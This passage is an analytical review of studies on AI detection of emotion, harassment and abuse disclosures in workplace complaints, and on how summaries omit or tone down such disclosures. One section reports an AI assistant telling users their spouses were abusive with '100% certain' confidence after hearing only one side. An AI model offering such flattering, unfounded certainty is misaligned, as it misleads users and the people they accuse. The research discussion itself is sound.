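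The calibration figures are good. Calibration error measures the gap between average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, within groups of predictions with similar confidence. An error of 0.038 means that the two differed by about four percentage points on average. The classifier was also slightly underconfident on IEMOCAP, with an average confidence of 59.2% and an accuracy of 62.8%. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in a system that refers uncertain cases to a person. A later section covers how well confidence works as a trigger for those referrals.

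Even when a classifier is well calibrated, its confidence applies only to the emotion label. It could label "I've asked to move to mornings" as neutral with 95% confidence and be right. That score would give no reason to check the sentence again, even if it is part of a disclosure.

Rare emotions caused a different problem. Almost half the turns in MELD's test data are neutral, and 118 are labelled as disgust or fear. The cheap classifier chose disgust or fear as its top label only twice, and its F1 for them was close to zero, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.533. The researchers then lowered the threshold, sending any turn with more than a 5% combined probability of a rare emotion to the language model, but this raised the F1 only to 0.167. Fear is presumably among the emotions an employer would most want to find in a staff survey, and a system can miss nearly all of it and still have a respectable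 weighted average.

The language model labeled neutral turns as emotional much more often when it was asked to reason step by step before answering. On MELD it got 52.5% of the neutral turns wrong, compared with 16.9% when the prompt only included examples. Two departments using the same model with slightly different instructions could therefore get very different estimates of how upset their staff are. A larger or newer model might be more consistent, but the study didn't test one.

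The researchers found that the system passed female and male speakers' turns to the language model at almost the same rate (45.3% and 45.6%). They couldn't check for differences by dialect or age because the datasets lacked that information. An employer whose staff use several varieties of English would have to test for dialect differences on its own texts.

### When the emotion changes partway through

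Both methods did much worse when a speaker's emotion changed. On IEMOCAP, the classifier's F1 was 0.687 on turns where the emotion stayed the same and 0.464 on turns where it changed. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.583 to 0.473. The emotion changed in 681 of the 1,622 turns.

The classifier was somewhat less confident on turns with a shift, so the combined system passed 53.3% of them to the language model, compared with 39.7% of other turns. Nearly half of the shifts kept the classifier's label. Since the language model's F1 on shifts was only 0.473, passing turns to it offered little improvement overall. These percentages should be read with some caution because the paper reports the rate of passing turns on inconsistently, with a second set of figures that is much lower for two of the datasets.

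None of the data came from a workplace or contact centre, and actors may change emotion more abruptly than people who write to a personnel department. Still, the message where someone's mood changes is often the one a reader should notice. An employee may send three cheerful messages about the Christmas party and then a short one saying she won't come after all. The classifier that averages in earlier messages has useful context when the mood is stable, but when the mood changes, that context may pull the label towards the old mood.

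### Models that outscore people on emotional-intelligence tests

There is strong evidence that language models can reason well about emotions. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models on five published tests: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The paper compared the results with people's average scores from the studies in which the tests' creators first tried them.

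| Test | What it asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective response to a difficult situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | The emotion a situation would cause, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Helpful thoughts about one's own situation at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | How to deal with another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

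The models averaged 81% overall and humans 56%, and every model beat the human average on every test. Some of the models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were less capable ones even at the time, so there is little reason to think current models would do worse.

The answers to the first three tests may have been in the models' training data, since the questions are available online. But the questions for GECo Regulation are under copyright, and the models did best on that test, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more serious problem with the comparison is that most of the people tested were students, and none of the groups consisted of experienced investigators or counsellors.

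In a second experiment, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both old and new versions. Other participants judged 88% of the new scenarios to be not very similar to any original. Average difficulty was equivalent, at 62% correct for the originals and 63% for the new versions, but individual tests differed. People got 93% right on the new STEM and 69% on the original, but only 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. Even so, ChatGPT-4 needed more than recall to write plausible emotional situations with defensible answers.

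Other studies found similar results. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* that models could beat people at judging social situations. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* tested the older GPT-3.5 on STEU questions. The model did much better than chance, but its results depended on whether the prompt included earlier answers or first asked for an appraisal of the situation.

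### What the tests leave out

In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the model must choose which of five emotions, including relief, Alfonso is most likely to feel. The question gives the model the relevant event, the fact that Alfonso feels something and a list that contains the answer. The model also doesn't have to consider whether Alfonso is hiding his feelings.

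The car park complaint would make a good question of this kind. A colleague has started walking a woman to her car after late shifts, and she has asked to move to mornings. Is she most likely to feel proud, uneasy, amused, grateful or bored? A capable model would probably choose "uneasy". In a real inbox, nobody has picked out those two facts and put them together. If the instruction is to list the main topics, a model could return "rota" and have followed it perfectly.

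Every question in the tests also has a correct answer and carries the same weight. Disclosures are rare in a real inbox, and missing one may do far more harm than misreading ten minor complaints. Schlegel and colleagues distinguish between what people can do at their best and what they usually do when tired, busy or in a bad mood. They suggest that models may be more consistent. That seems plausible for a fixed task, but a model's usual performance also depends on what its users ask for, and a test with direct questions about feelings is close to the best case.

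A study of healthcare conversations comes closer to measuring usual performance. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) examined chats in which people acted out a medical scenario and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B or Command R+, all from 2024, what to do. Two experts rated 12 of the longest conversations from a set of 1,800, using an adapted version of an instrument for selecting medical students.

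The models were mostly polite, but their sensitivity varied between conversations. Llama 3 received two positive and two negative ratings for sensitivity, and GPT-4o received one positive, one negative and two neutral. Models sometimes opened by saying they were "sorry to hear" about a symptom, then listed alarming diagnoses without commenting on how the person might feel. In one conversation, a user with severe stomach pain asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the model replied that it could find no information about this.

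The experts gave the lowest ratings for structure, which includes asking the right questions at the right time. The models rarely did this, leaving users to work out which facts mattered. In complaints, this matters more than a missing "sorry", because an indirect disclosure often becomes clear only when someone asks what happened next.

Twelve conversations are far too few to rank the models, and choosing the longest may have favoured those that went badly. The participants weren't really ill, and there were no doctors for comparison. Newer models may also produce better questions, so the study's conclusion that "current" models lack the necessary skills goes beyond its evidence. But the findings are compatible with high scores on emotional-intelligence tests, because a model can identify a frightened person's need for a clear answer and still fail to give one when the conversation doesn't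 present fear as the problem to solve.

An organisation that uses a language model can easily narrow part of this gap by asking it, for every message, whether the writer may be avoiding someone or in danger, and which words suggest it. This makes the task more like the tests on which models do well. It would also produce false alarms about parents who want mornings because of school hours, and its value depends on how well models can distinguish these parents from people who are avoiding someone or in danger.

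## Recognising harassment and intent in text

The woman who asked for morning shifts may be avoiding a colleague, or she may have a child to collect from school. Her message may not contain the facts a reader needs to tell which. Laws and workplace policies define harassment differently, but an investigator will usually want to establish most of the following.

| What a reader must establish | Can one message show it? |
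|---|---|
| Conduct: what the person did | Yes, if the message is itself abusive or describes the act plainly |
| Whether it was unwelcome | Sometimes, if the writer says so. A polite reply or no reply shows little |
| Power: whether one person controls the other's shifts, pay or prospects | Rarely, unless the writer mentions it |
| Repetition | Only if the writer describes earlier events |
| Effect on the person | Partly, though people often play it down |
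| The accused person's intent, where it matters | Almost never, except in an open threat or demand |

A single message can be enough to identify harassment. If a supervisor writes to an employee that she must sleep with him or lose her shifts, the message shows his conduct, his power and most of his intent. The stockroom comment describes an assault, so nobody needs to wait for a second incident. Implicit harassment is harder to recognise because it shows only through context, pattern or power. The car park complaint describes conduct and hints at repetition, but the reader has to infer that the walks are unwelcome and can't tell whether the man has any power over her.

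### Harmless messages that form a pattern

Suppose a supervisor sends a new employee these invented messages over two weeks:

- Monday: "Great first week! Did you get home all right?"
- Wednesday: "You went out by the side door. I was going to walk you to your car."
- Friday: "Saw you were online at midnight. Can't sleep?"
- Tuesday: "I've put you on lates with me. More fun!"
- Thursday: "You've gone quiet. Have I done something?"
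- Friday: "Your probation review is due. Coffee first?"

A classifier that judges messages one at a time could reasonably label each of the six harmless. Together, the messages show a man who controls her shifts and her probation, notices when she leaves and when she is awake, and keeps writing after she has stopped answering. He may be an overfriendly manager who would stop if she asked, but someone should find out, and the reason to do so is only apparent when the messages are read together.

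Some rough arithmetic shows how much a message-by-message score can lose. Assume that one in 100 sequences like this comes from someone who is harassing the recipient, and that each message is twice as likely to come from such a person as from an ordinary colleague. One message raises the probability from 1% to 2%. If all six count as independent evidence, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^6 = \frac{64}{99}$$

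which is a probability of 39%. Independence is too generous an assumption, because a chatty manager who sends one such message will probably send more. Still, software that reports the highest or the average single-message score would never get above 2%.

Research on abusive language has mostly used single sentences or posts. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by using GPT-5.2 to generate more than 6,000 synthetic dialogues from crime definitions, official statistics and reviews of domestic homicides. In one, a man asks his partner for a photo to prove she is on the bus, then for her location, and says he is asking for "basic respect". The team planned each story's events before adding abusive language to some of the perpetrator's messages, so the control doesn't depend on the insults. Synthetic dialogues can't show how often real abuse looks like this, but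 *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) also describes everyday speech as the means of control in abusive relationships. It warns about AI-written scripts that present controlling behaviour as care, and an offer to walk someone to her car can be either.

### Abuse in the messages themselves

Software may have to detect abuse both in harassing messages, such as those from a supervisor, and in complaints that describe them. A detector built for harassing messages looks for hostility in the writer's own words, so it may flag a victim who repeats what someone called her. Good results on one kind of text are weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the other.

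*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test of the first kind. Twenty-six adolescents, some at risk of suicide, donated 80,053 Instagram messages. The test used 7,525 messages that other people had sent them. Human annotators had labelled 40 of these as harassment. Llama 4 Scout, an open model released by Meta in 2025, received each message with the 50 before it. If it answered "harassment", it received a second prompt to reconsider more cautiously, which cut the false alarms from 156 to 109.

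| System | Harassment found, of 40 | False alarms, of 7,485 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout with earlier messages | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| toxic-bert, an older toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 | 9% |
| Majority vote of 30 classifiers trained on public data | 16 | 82 | 16% |

The language model did best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of context, because the model is also much larger and newer than the systems it was compared with. With only 40 cases, the measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true recall of about 45% to 74%. The researchers also refined their prompts over dozens of rounds on the same labelled messages they used for their reported results, so recall on new messages may well be lower. The overall accuracy they report, 98%, is lower than the 99.5% a program would have reached by never flagging anything.

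The system tended to miss indirect hostility. One missed message, in the researchers' paraphrase, was "I've already loathed him for a long time, like many years." This seems to be about someone who isn't in the conversation, and a reasonable person might not call it harassment. Some of the 16 misses may therefore be problems with the labels.

Akben and Satko, whose plain prompt found half of the microaggressions they had planted in workplace emails, also tried a way to find more. GPT-4o-mini compared emails in pairs and chose the more harmful one. A chess rating formula then turned the choices into scores. If two emails have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A "wins" is

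$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and the winner gains more points when the formula did not expect it to win. Recall rose from 50% to 82%, but precision fell from 98% to 82%. That looks like a good exchange when half the emails contain a microaggression, as they did here. If only 100 in 10,000 did, the plain prompt would find 50 of them with about 100 false alarms, and the ranking would find 82 with nearly 1,800.

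Planted sentences are also easier to find than remarks that depend on something outside the text. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments that were implicitly hostile to women. With a prompt in English, the model recognised 77.1% of them from the comment alone and 89.1% when it also had the headline of the news story. The best result was 92.3%, when software supplied relevant passages from two books on misogyny. The same passages lowered recall from 96.6% to 72.3% on 2,344 English texts, many of which were cruder and needed less background to interpret.

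Every text in both collections was misogynistic, so these results don't measure false alarms. A program that labelled everything as misogynistic would have had a recall of 100%. Explanations were a better test of understanding, and the model did worse on them. Two of the researchers scored a sample of explanations from 0 (unsupported or wrong) to 2 (correct and well supported). The Italian explanations averaged 0.59 without outside sources and 0.93 with the books, so even the better average was slightly below partly right.

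One commenter replied to a post about a woman who covers her body at night to be safe. The comment said that a man only has to say one wrong word to get beaten up, which recast men as the real victims. The software looked up an Italian slang verb for exposing one's breasts because the post mentioned breasts, but this did not help explain the comment. An investigator who relied on such an explanation could have the right label without a good reason for it.

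### Accounts of abuse, and what the accused intended

Studies of written accounts are more relevant to complaints. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and rewrote each in four versions that differed only in the gender of the writer and the partner. They then asked four models whether the post described partner violence, defined to include psychological abuse and control, and whether the partner intended to exert power and control. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the two mixed-gender versions.

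| Model | Violence: woman writes about man | Violence: man writes about woman | Intent: woman writes about man | Intent: man writes about woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 21.7% |

On the same posts, Llama 4 and Gemini 3 found violence about twice as often as the other two. An organisation's choice of model could therefore affect the result more than the gender of the people in the complaint. The posts had no human labels to show which models were more accurate.

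The differences in intent are harder to justify. Llama 4 attributed controlling intent to men ten percentage points more often than to women, even though the partner behaves identically in both versions. The partner's gender might justify a different estimate of danger, since men's violence tends to cause more serious injuries, but it hardly justifies a different judgement of what the partner meant to do. The small differences deserve less weight because the paper has some apparent errors. All ten Gemini figures for couples of two women are identical to those for two men, and the OpenAI model is listed as a version of GPT-5 in one table and GPT-4o in another.

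An employer who asks a model whether the accused man intended harm will get a fluent answer based on one side's account. The employer would do better to ask which of his reported words or acts bear on his intent, and let the people who interview him judge whether he meant harm.

Accounts can also contain an excuse for the other person, as the car park complaint does. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested how models handle such excuses. In its scenario, a woman writes that her boyfriend wants to see her phone's location and that she was wrong to refuse, and she asks for help with a letter of apology. The researchers varied the boyfriend's reason and his distress across eight versions, translated these into nine languages, and sent each translation to seven models seven times in June 2026, which produced 3,528 replies. They scored whether the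 model declined to write the letter and, separately, whether it named the tracking as control, challenged her self-blame and affirmed her right to decide.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in every language and did nearly all of the rest. The other five, which included DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, declined in 70% of English replies and 20% of Chinese ones. How often these five named the control also depended on the boyfriend's excuse. In Hindi, they named it in 53% of replies when his only reason was love, 83% when he wanted to keep her safe, and 40% when an earlier girlfriend had cheated on him. In English, the rates varied less, from 54% to 64%.

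A human resources department that receives complaints in several languages should therefore test the model in each one. But the study used only one scripted situation, in which the woman explicitly mentions the tracking, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would notice less obvious behaviour, such as a man walking a colleague to her car.

### Recognising abuse and responding to it

The same experiment shows that a model can recognise controlling behaviour and still help with it. When love was the only reason, the five weaker models identified the control about as often in Chinese (60%) as in English (64%), but they were far more likely to write the letter anyway in Chinese. Similarly, a system can identify a problem in its summary and still draft a reply that makes it worse.

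Whether refusal is the best response is debatable. Chang and colleagues counted a reply as inadequate if it refused to write the letter but offered a gentler version. A woman who fears what will happen that evening may have good reasons to placate her partner, and an adviser would want to ask about them first.

Conversely, a system that recognises abuse poorly can still respond to it well. Lu and colleagues had Llama 4 Scout, which missed 16 of the 40 harassing messages, write replies for recipients of harassment. Three evaluators compared these with the replies the adolescents had sent in 100 cases. They judged the model's replies more helpful about 80% of the time, although the adolescents' own replies sounded more natural. Nobody sent the model's replies, so their effect is unknown. Human labels could have supplied at most 41 of the 100 cases. The rest came from the detector, whose flags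 had mostly been wrong, so many of the "harassment" cases may have been ordinary messages.

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played an HR officer in a game and wrote emails to resolve difficult situations. People passed 23.5% of the scenarios and language models passed 48–54%. GPT-4o judged the emails and may give higher scores to the kind a language model writes, and other judge models differed on how blunt an email should be. More importantly, the game presents the difficult situation to the player, so it doesn't test whether they would notice one in a full inbox, as an HR officer must.

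### False alarms

A person can read a flagged text and dismiss a false alarm, but the alarm can still do harm, especially if it names someone. The man from the car park could find that his manager has changed his shifts and that colleagues have heard why, and a record of the suspicion could remain after an investigator clears him. False alarms also take up time that investigators need for real complaints, and staff who see colleagues wrongly accused may trust the process less when they need it themselves.

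The numbers are worse for people than for messages. In the Instagram test, 1.46% of harmless messages set off an alarm. If the same rate applied independently to workplace messages, the chance that someone who sent 100 harmless ones would have at least one flagged is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0146)^{100} \approx 0.77$$

In practice, the errors would be concentrated among fewer people, and adults at work write differently from teenagers on Instagram. Even so, an employer that scanned every message this way would soon have a record of flagged messages for a large share of its staff, with the most flags for the people who joke or swear most.

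Context can prevent some posts from being wrongly labelled as abusive. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 18% of posts as abusive when they saw them alone, but 10% when they also saw the conversation. Many posts that look abusive on their own are apparently quotations, jokes between friends or replies to something worse.

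Quoted slurs are the most troubling case for a complaints department. Someone who reports that a colleague called her a slur has to use the word or describe it. Software that reacts to the word will treat her message as the offensive one, as the Foreign Office's content filter might. An instruction to identify who said the words, and to whom, would help because the answer is usually in the text.

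Banter is harder to classify. In *Not All Jokes Land*, Shafiei and Saffari (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write workplace jokes, kept 304 of them, and asked five models from 2024 to label each as offensive, mildly inappropriate, neutral or wholesome. The average F1 for offensive jokes was 0.32 on Claude's jokes and 0.26 on GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5 72B correctly labelled none of the offensive jokes written by GPT-4o.

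The labels behind this apparent failure to notice offence are open to dispute. As an example of an offensive joke that two models labelled neutral, the researchers give the joke that an Italian office takes its deadlines about as seriously as Sicilian drivers take speed limits. An Italian employee might make that joke about her own team. Two men chose the labels treated as correct, with a third to settle disagreements, and a Llama model with only one billion parameters outscored Qwen overall. Scores may therefore partly measure how closely a model's labels match three men's idea of offence. The researchers also removed every joke that mentioned gender, so the study did not test sexual banter, which is what a harassment investigator would most need to judge.

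Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. None reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. When the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, the models changed their justifications more than their decisions. All four general models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. But whether the word is an insult often depends on who wrote the post, and no model can learn that from a definition.

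A chatbot can also raise a false alarm by agreeing with whoever is typing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which an AI assistant told users that their spouses were abusive, using phrases such as "100% certain" and "textbook abuse". Some of those spouses may have been abusive, but the assistant had heard only one side and could not tell. If an employee brought such a conversation to HR as evidence, the assistant's certainty would add no facts to the employee's own account.

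### When people disagree about the right answer

All these figures compare software with human judgement, so they are only as good as the agreement between the humans. In the Instagram study, two annotators gave the same label to 97.2% of messages. This sounds excellent, but harassment was so rare that two people could agree almost all the time by saying "no" to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

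$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.112, so chance alone would have produced about 96.8% agreement. Together, the two figures imply that when at least one annotator called a message harassment, both did so only 6–7% of the time. A third person settled the disagreements.

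The choice of that third person could change the results considerably. If someone else had rejected 10 of the 40 harassment labels, the model's recall with the same output could have ranged from 47%, if it had caught all 10, to 80%, if it had caught none of them.

Annotators who know the subject from experience don't necessarily agree either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels for the 300 posts with slurs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on a scale similar to kappa's, was 0.21, 0.15 and 0.06 for the three words. The 21 annotators were volunteers from networks for people who work in AI, and they had no training for the task, which may have lowered agreement. They disagreed partly because they didn't know who had written a post or why. Interviews suggested that the annotators' own histories also mattered, and more context wouldn't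 remove that source of disagreement. When people in the affected group agree this little, no system could match them all, so a system's low score partly reflects the lack of a single right answer.

Researchers often let annotators discuss their disagreements and then report the new, higher agreement. Among the three people who compared replies to harassment, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.28 to 0.98 after four meetings. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but the second figure doesn't show how closely three new readers would agree. Before measuring its software's accuracy, an employer should have two experienced investigators label the same sample separately. If they often disagree about a type of complaint, a single accuracy figure for it means little, and the software should pass on the reasons for concern instead of a verdict.

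### Would newer models with the full context do better?

The strongest objection is that most of the failures come from old or small models that were given very little context, and that a 2026 model given the whole conversation would not fail in the same way. The models used in these studies lend this objection some support.

| Study | Text | Models | Includes a 2026 frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
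| Chang and colleagues | Scripted account of control | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and five others | Yes |
| Prama and colleagues | Accounts of relationships | GPT, Gemini 3, Llama 4, Grok 3 | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Private messages | Llama 4 Scout | No |
| Crescenzi and colleagues | Implicit misogyny | Llama 3.1 8B | No |
| Shafiei and Saffari | Workplace jokes | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three others | No |
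| Akben and Satko | Workplace emails | GPT-4o-mini | No |
| Chance and Chang | Posts with slurs | GPT-4o and seven others | No |

Only one study tested a 2026 frontier model, and that model hardly ever failed. The other six don't justify concluding that current models can't recognise harassment. A current model would probably do much better than Llama 3.1 8B at explaining an indirect insult, and better than GPT-4o-mini at finding a microaggression in an email.

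The second half of the objection, about context, is weaker because someone has to supply the context. Brook and Markov used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write background information for 21,480 tweets and gave it to a separate classifier. The best version raised the average F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. A model can provide background on public figures and coded phrases, but not on whether the man in the car park is the complainant's supervisor. That information is in the personnel system, if anywhere, and there may be no record of what he says on the way to the car.

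With the supervisor's six messages, the rota and an organisation chart, a good current model could plausibly establish what he did, how often he did it and what formal power he held. It might do this more reliably than a manager who reads one email at a time. Someone would still have to ask the employee whether she minded and how it affected her, and ask the supervisor what he meant. None of these studies gave a frontier model the complete file of a real workplace complaint. An employer could do so with closed cases, running the model once with the complaint alone and once with everything the investigator collected, to see which errors disappear.

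## What summaries leave out

An employer with a crowded inbox might use software to reduce the car park complaint to one line:

> "Employee requests morning shifts and clarity on the rota."

Her message supports everything in this line. She asked for mornings and wanted a clearer rota. But the line doesn't mention the man or the walks to her car, so a manager who reads nothing else has no reason to speak to her.

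This literal summary leaves something out. A summary can also add something the source doesn't say, or change the tone so that the writer sounds more or less worried than she did. A check that catches one of these faults can easily miss the others.

| Possible summary | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Employee requests morning shifts and clarity on the rota. | Omission: the man and the walks are missing |
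| A colleague follows the employee to her car. She wants mornings. | Fabrication: she wrote that he walks her there, and never called him a colleague |
| A man kindly sees the employee to her car after late shifts. She prefers mornings and would welcome a clearer rota. | Tone change: it sounds like an arrangement she is happy with |

Her complaint is hard to summarize faithfully in fewer words. One faithful version is only a word shorter than her 39-word original: "A man has started walking her to her car after late shifts, and she is sure he means nothing by it. She has asked for mornings, which she says suit her anyway, and finds the new rota confusing." An open accusation is much easier to shorten. "Employee reports assault by manager in stockroom on Thursday" keeps the essentials of the stockroom comment in nine words. An indirect disclosure depends on how several small details fit together,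 so cutting any one can lose it.

### How a disclosure disappears

A language model produces a summary in a single pass, so the steps below describe changes to the text, not separate parts of the software. The first step is selection. A model asked for the main points has to favour some sentences over others, and requests look central because somebody must act on them. The complaint seems to contain two requests, for mornings and for a clearer rota, but the sentence about the walks contains none.

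Compression removes the links between details. The walks happen after late shifts, which a move to mornings would end, but a reader can make that connection only if the summary keeps both details. Small words like "started" and "anyway" are also clues for an experienced reader, but they add little to the stated facts, so a model cutting 39 words to nine will probably drop them.

The model also rewrites what remains in the usual language of office records. "I've asked" becomes "employee requests", which leaves no obvious place for her defence of the man. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, models that edited essays cut pronouns in much the same way.

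Summaries can also focus too much on the opening of a text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. They split each original into thirds and used software to score how similar each third was to the summary. They counted a summary as too focused on the opening if the first third scored over 0.05 higher than the middle third. On average, 5.94% of summaries met this threshold.

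The effect is small, and some of it may be harmless. An interviewer often introduces the main subject at the start, so a good summary should resemble the opening. The models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Phi-3-mini and two small versions of Llama 3) are also old or small. But if an employee writes two paragraphs about annual leave before making a disclosure, the disclosure falls in the part of the text that these models' summaries reflected slightly less.

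### Calmer than the original

Alessa and colleagues also checked whether the summaries changed the framing of a text. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the four models and both kinds of text. The rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both on reviews.

Summaries rarely changed a text's sentiment from positive to negative or the reverse. Nearly all the changes were into or out of neutral. In the news interviews, between 8.9% and 13.1% of all summaries turned a negative text into a neutral one, while 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral text into a negative one. Some of the changes may not be real, because GPT-4o-mini could label a text on the border between neutral and negative differently when given a shorter version of it.

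The evidence on newer commercial products points more clearly in one direction. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets and summarised each with the built-in tools of three browsers. A language model then rated anger and fear in the articles and summaries as absent, moderate or strong, and checked every summary sentence against the article. In the table, the figures for "toned down" cover only articles that expressed the emotion, and the last column covers articles that expressed no fear.

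| Browser | Summary sentences supported | Anger toned down | Fear toned down | Fear introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 73% | 27% | 6% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 42% | 17% | 14% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | 82.8% | 56.1% | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The browsers added anger to their summaries of only 2.3% of the articles that had none. Most of their factual errors were also mild. On average, 2.5% of a summary's sentences contradicted the article and 14.7% contained something that couldn't be confirmed from it. The researchers examined 90 summaries by hand and found few inventions. The usual faults were loose wording and added background.

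Edge had the most accurate summaries and also toned down anger the most. This is possible because the accuracy score measures only whether the sentences in a summary are supported by the original text, not whether anything is missing. The one-line version of the car park complaint would score 100%. An organisation whose supplier promises a very low rate of fabrication should therefore ask separately about omission and tone.

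The 56.1% figure comes from news articles, so it doesn't estimate how often software would tone down an angry employee's complaint. Xia and colleagues treat less anger as an improvement, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know what happened in Congress. In a complaint, the anger is the writer's own, and she may be angry because this is her third letter. An employer could instruct a model to keep emotional wording, whereas the browser tools provide a general summary for any reader. The lower figure for fear is mildly encouraging, though news stories usually state a danger openly and people who write to their employer often don't.

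### Whose needs sound smaller

A change of tone does more harm if it affects some people more than others. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for such a difference between men and women using real case notes from a London council, in which social workers described the needs of 617 older people. Llama 3 made a second version of each person's notes with the gender swapped, so that a Mrs Smith who couldn't move around her flat alone became a Mr Smith with the same difficulty. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

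The test relies on counterfactual fairness, which treats a system as fair to someone if its output would have been the same had only that person's gender been different. Summaries vary in wording, so Rickman compared their sentiment, their themes and how often each word appeared.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. The 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma wrote summaries of men that were more negative and more direct about physical and mental health, and it played down women's needs more often. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, lists "disabled", "unable" and "complex" among the health terms involved. Councils allocate care according to need, so a more negative summary may help the person it describes, and a woman whose summary sounds more cheerful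 could get fewer visits.

Rickman didn't measure care decisions, so this harm is plausible but unproven. He also excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would have changed the situation. The study therefore can't show how either model summarises a disclosure of abuse. It does show that two models of similar size and age can behave quite differently, so a good result for one is no reason to trust the other.

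The person reading a summary can't easily notice what it leaves out. A social worker who opens Mrs Smith's summary has no matching summary for a Mr Smith to compare it with, and each sentence may be accurate. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2026) suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot than a plain error.

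### Life stories without the worst events

The clearest examples of omission come from summaries of interviews in which Americans described their lives. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three models summarize part of each of 154 interviews. In that part, which averaged about 3,500 words, people divide their life into chapters. Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews read eight of them in full and judged the summaries.

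The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary mentioned a father's murder as a plain fact, although the interviewee had described it dramatically. A woman spoke at length about childhood sexual abuse, but the summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model omit the abuse, but they didn't test this.

A model's summary can leave out ordinary troubles too. A woman described a happy childhood, but also parents who struggled for money, two brothers with severe health problems, and a first job she didn't take because the training overwhelmed her. A human summary of her story kept all of this. Llama 3.1 8B kept the happy childhood and a job where she excelled, and listed "resilience", "gratitude" and "contentment" among her themes. The human summary was longer, so it had more room for the bad parts,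 but the model used some of its space to say that she was excited about the future.

The models could also make a person's story more negative. One man described early success at school and then an addiction connected with his family, but the summary presented his whole life as revolving around addiction. Another summary described a Black interviewee who had met few white people in positive circumstances as having a "hatred for white people". If software did this to a complaint, an employee who described several bad encounters with a manager could seem to have a grudge.

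The study has weaknesses as evidence about omission. The students at first believed that the summaries covered the entire interview, so Subbiah and colleagues dropped their two questions about completeness and removed the comments affected by the misunderstanding. The reported omissions come from the remaining written comments, and the study gives no omission rate. The models were also instructed to focus on how the person finds meaning in life, which invites an uplifting answer. A complaints department would presumably give different instructions.

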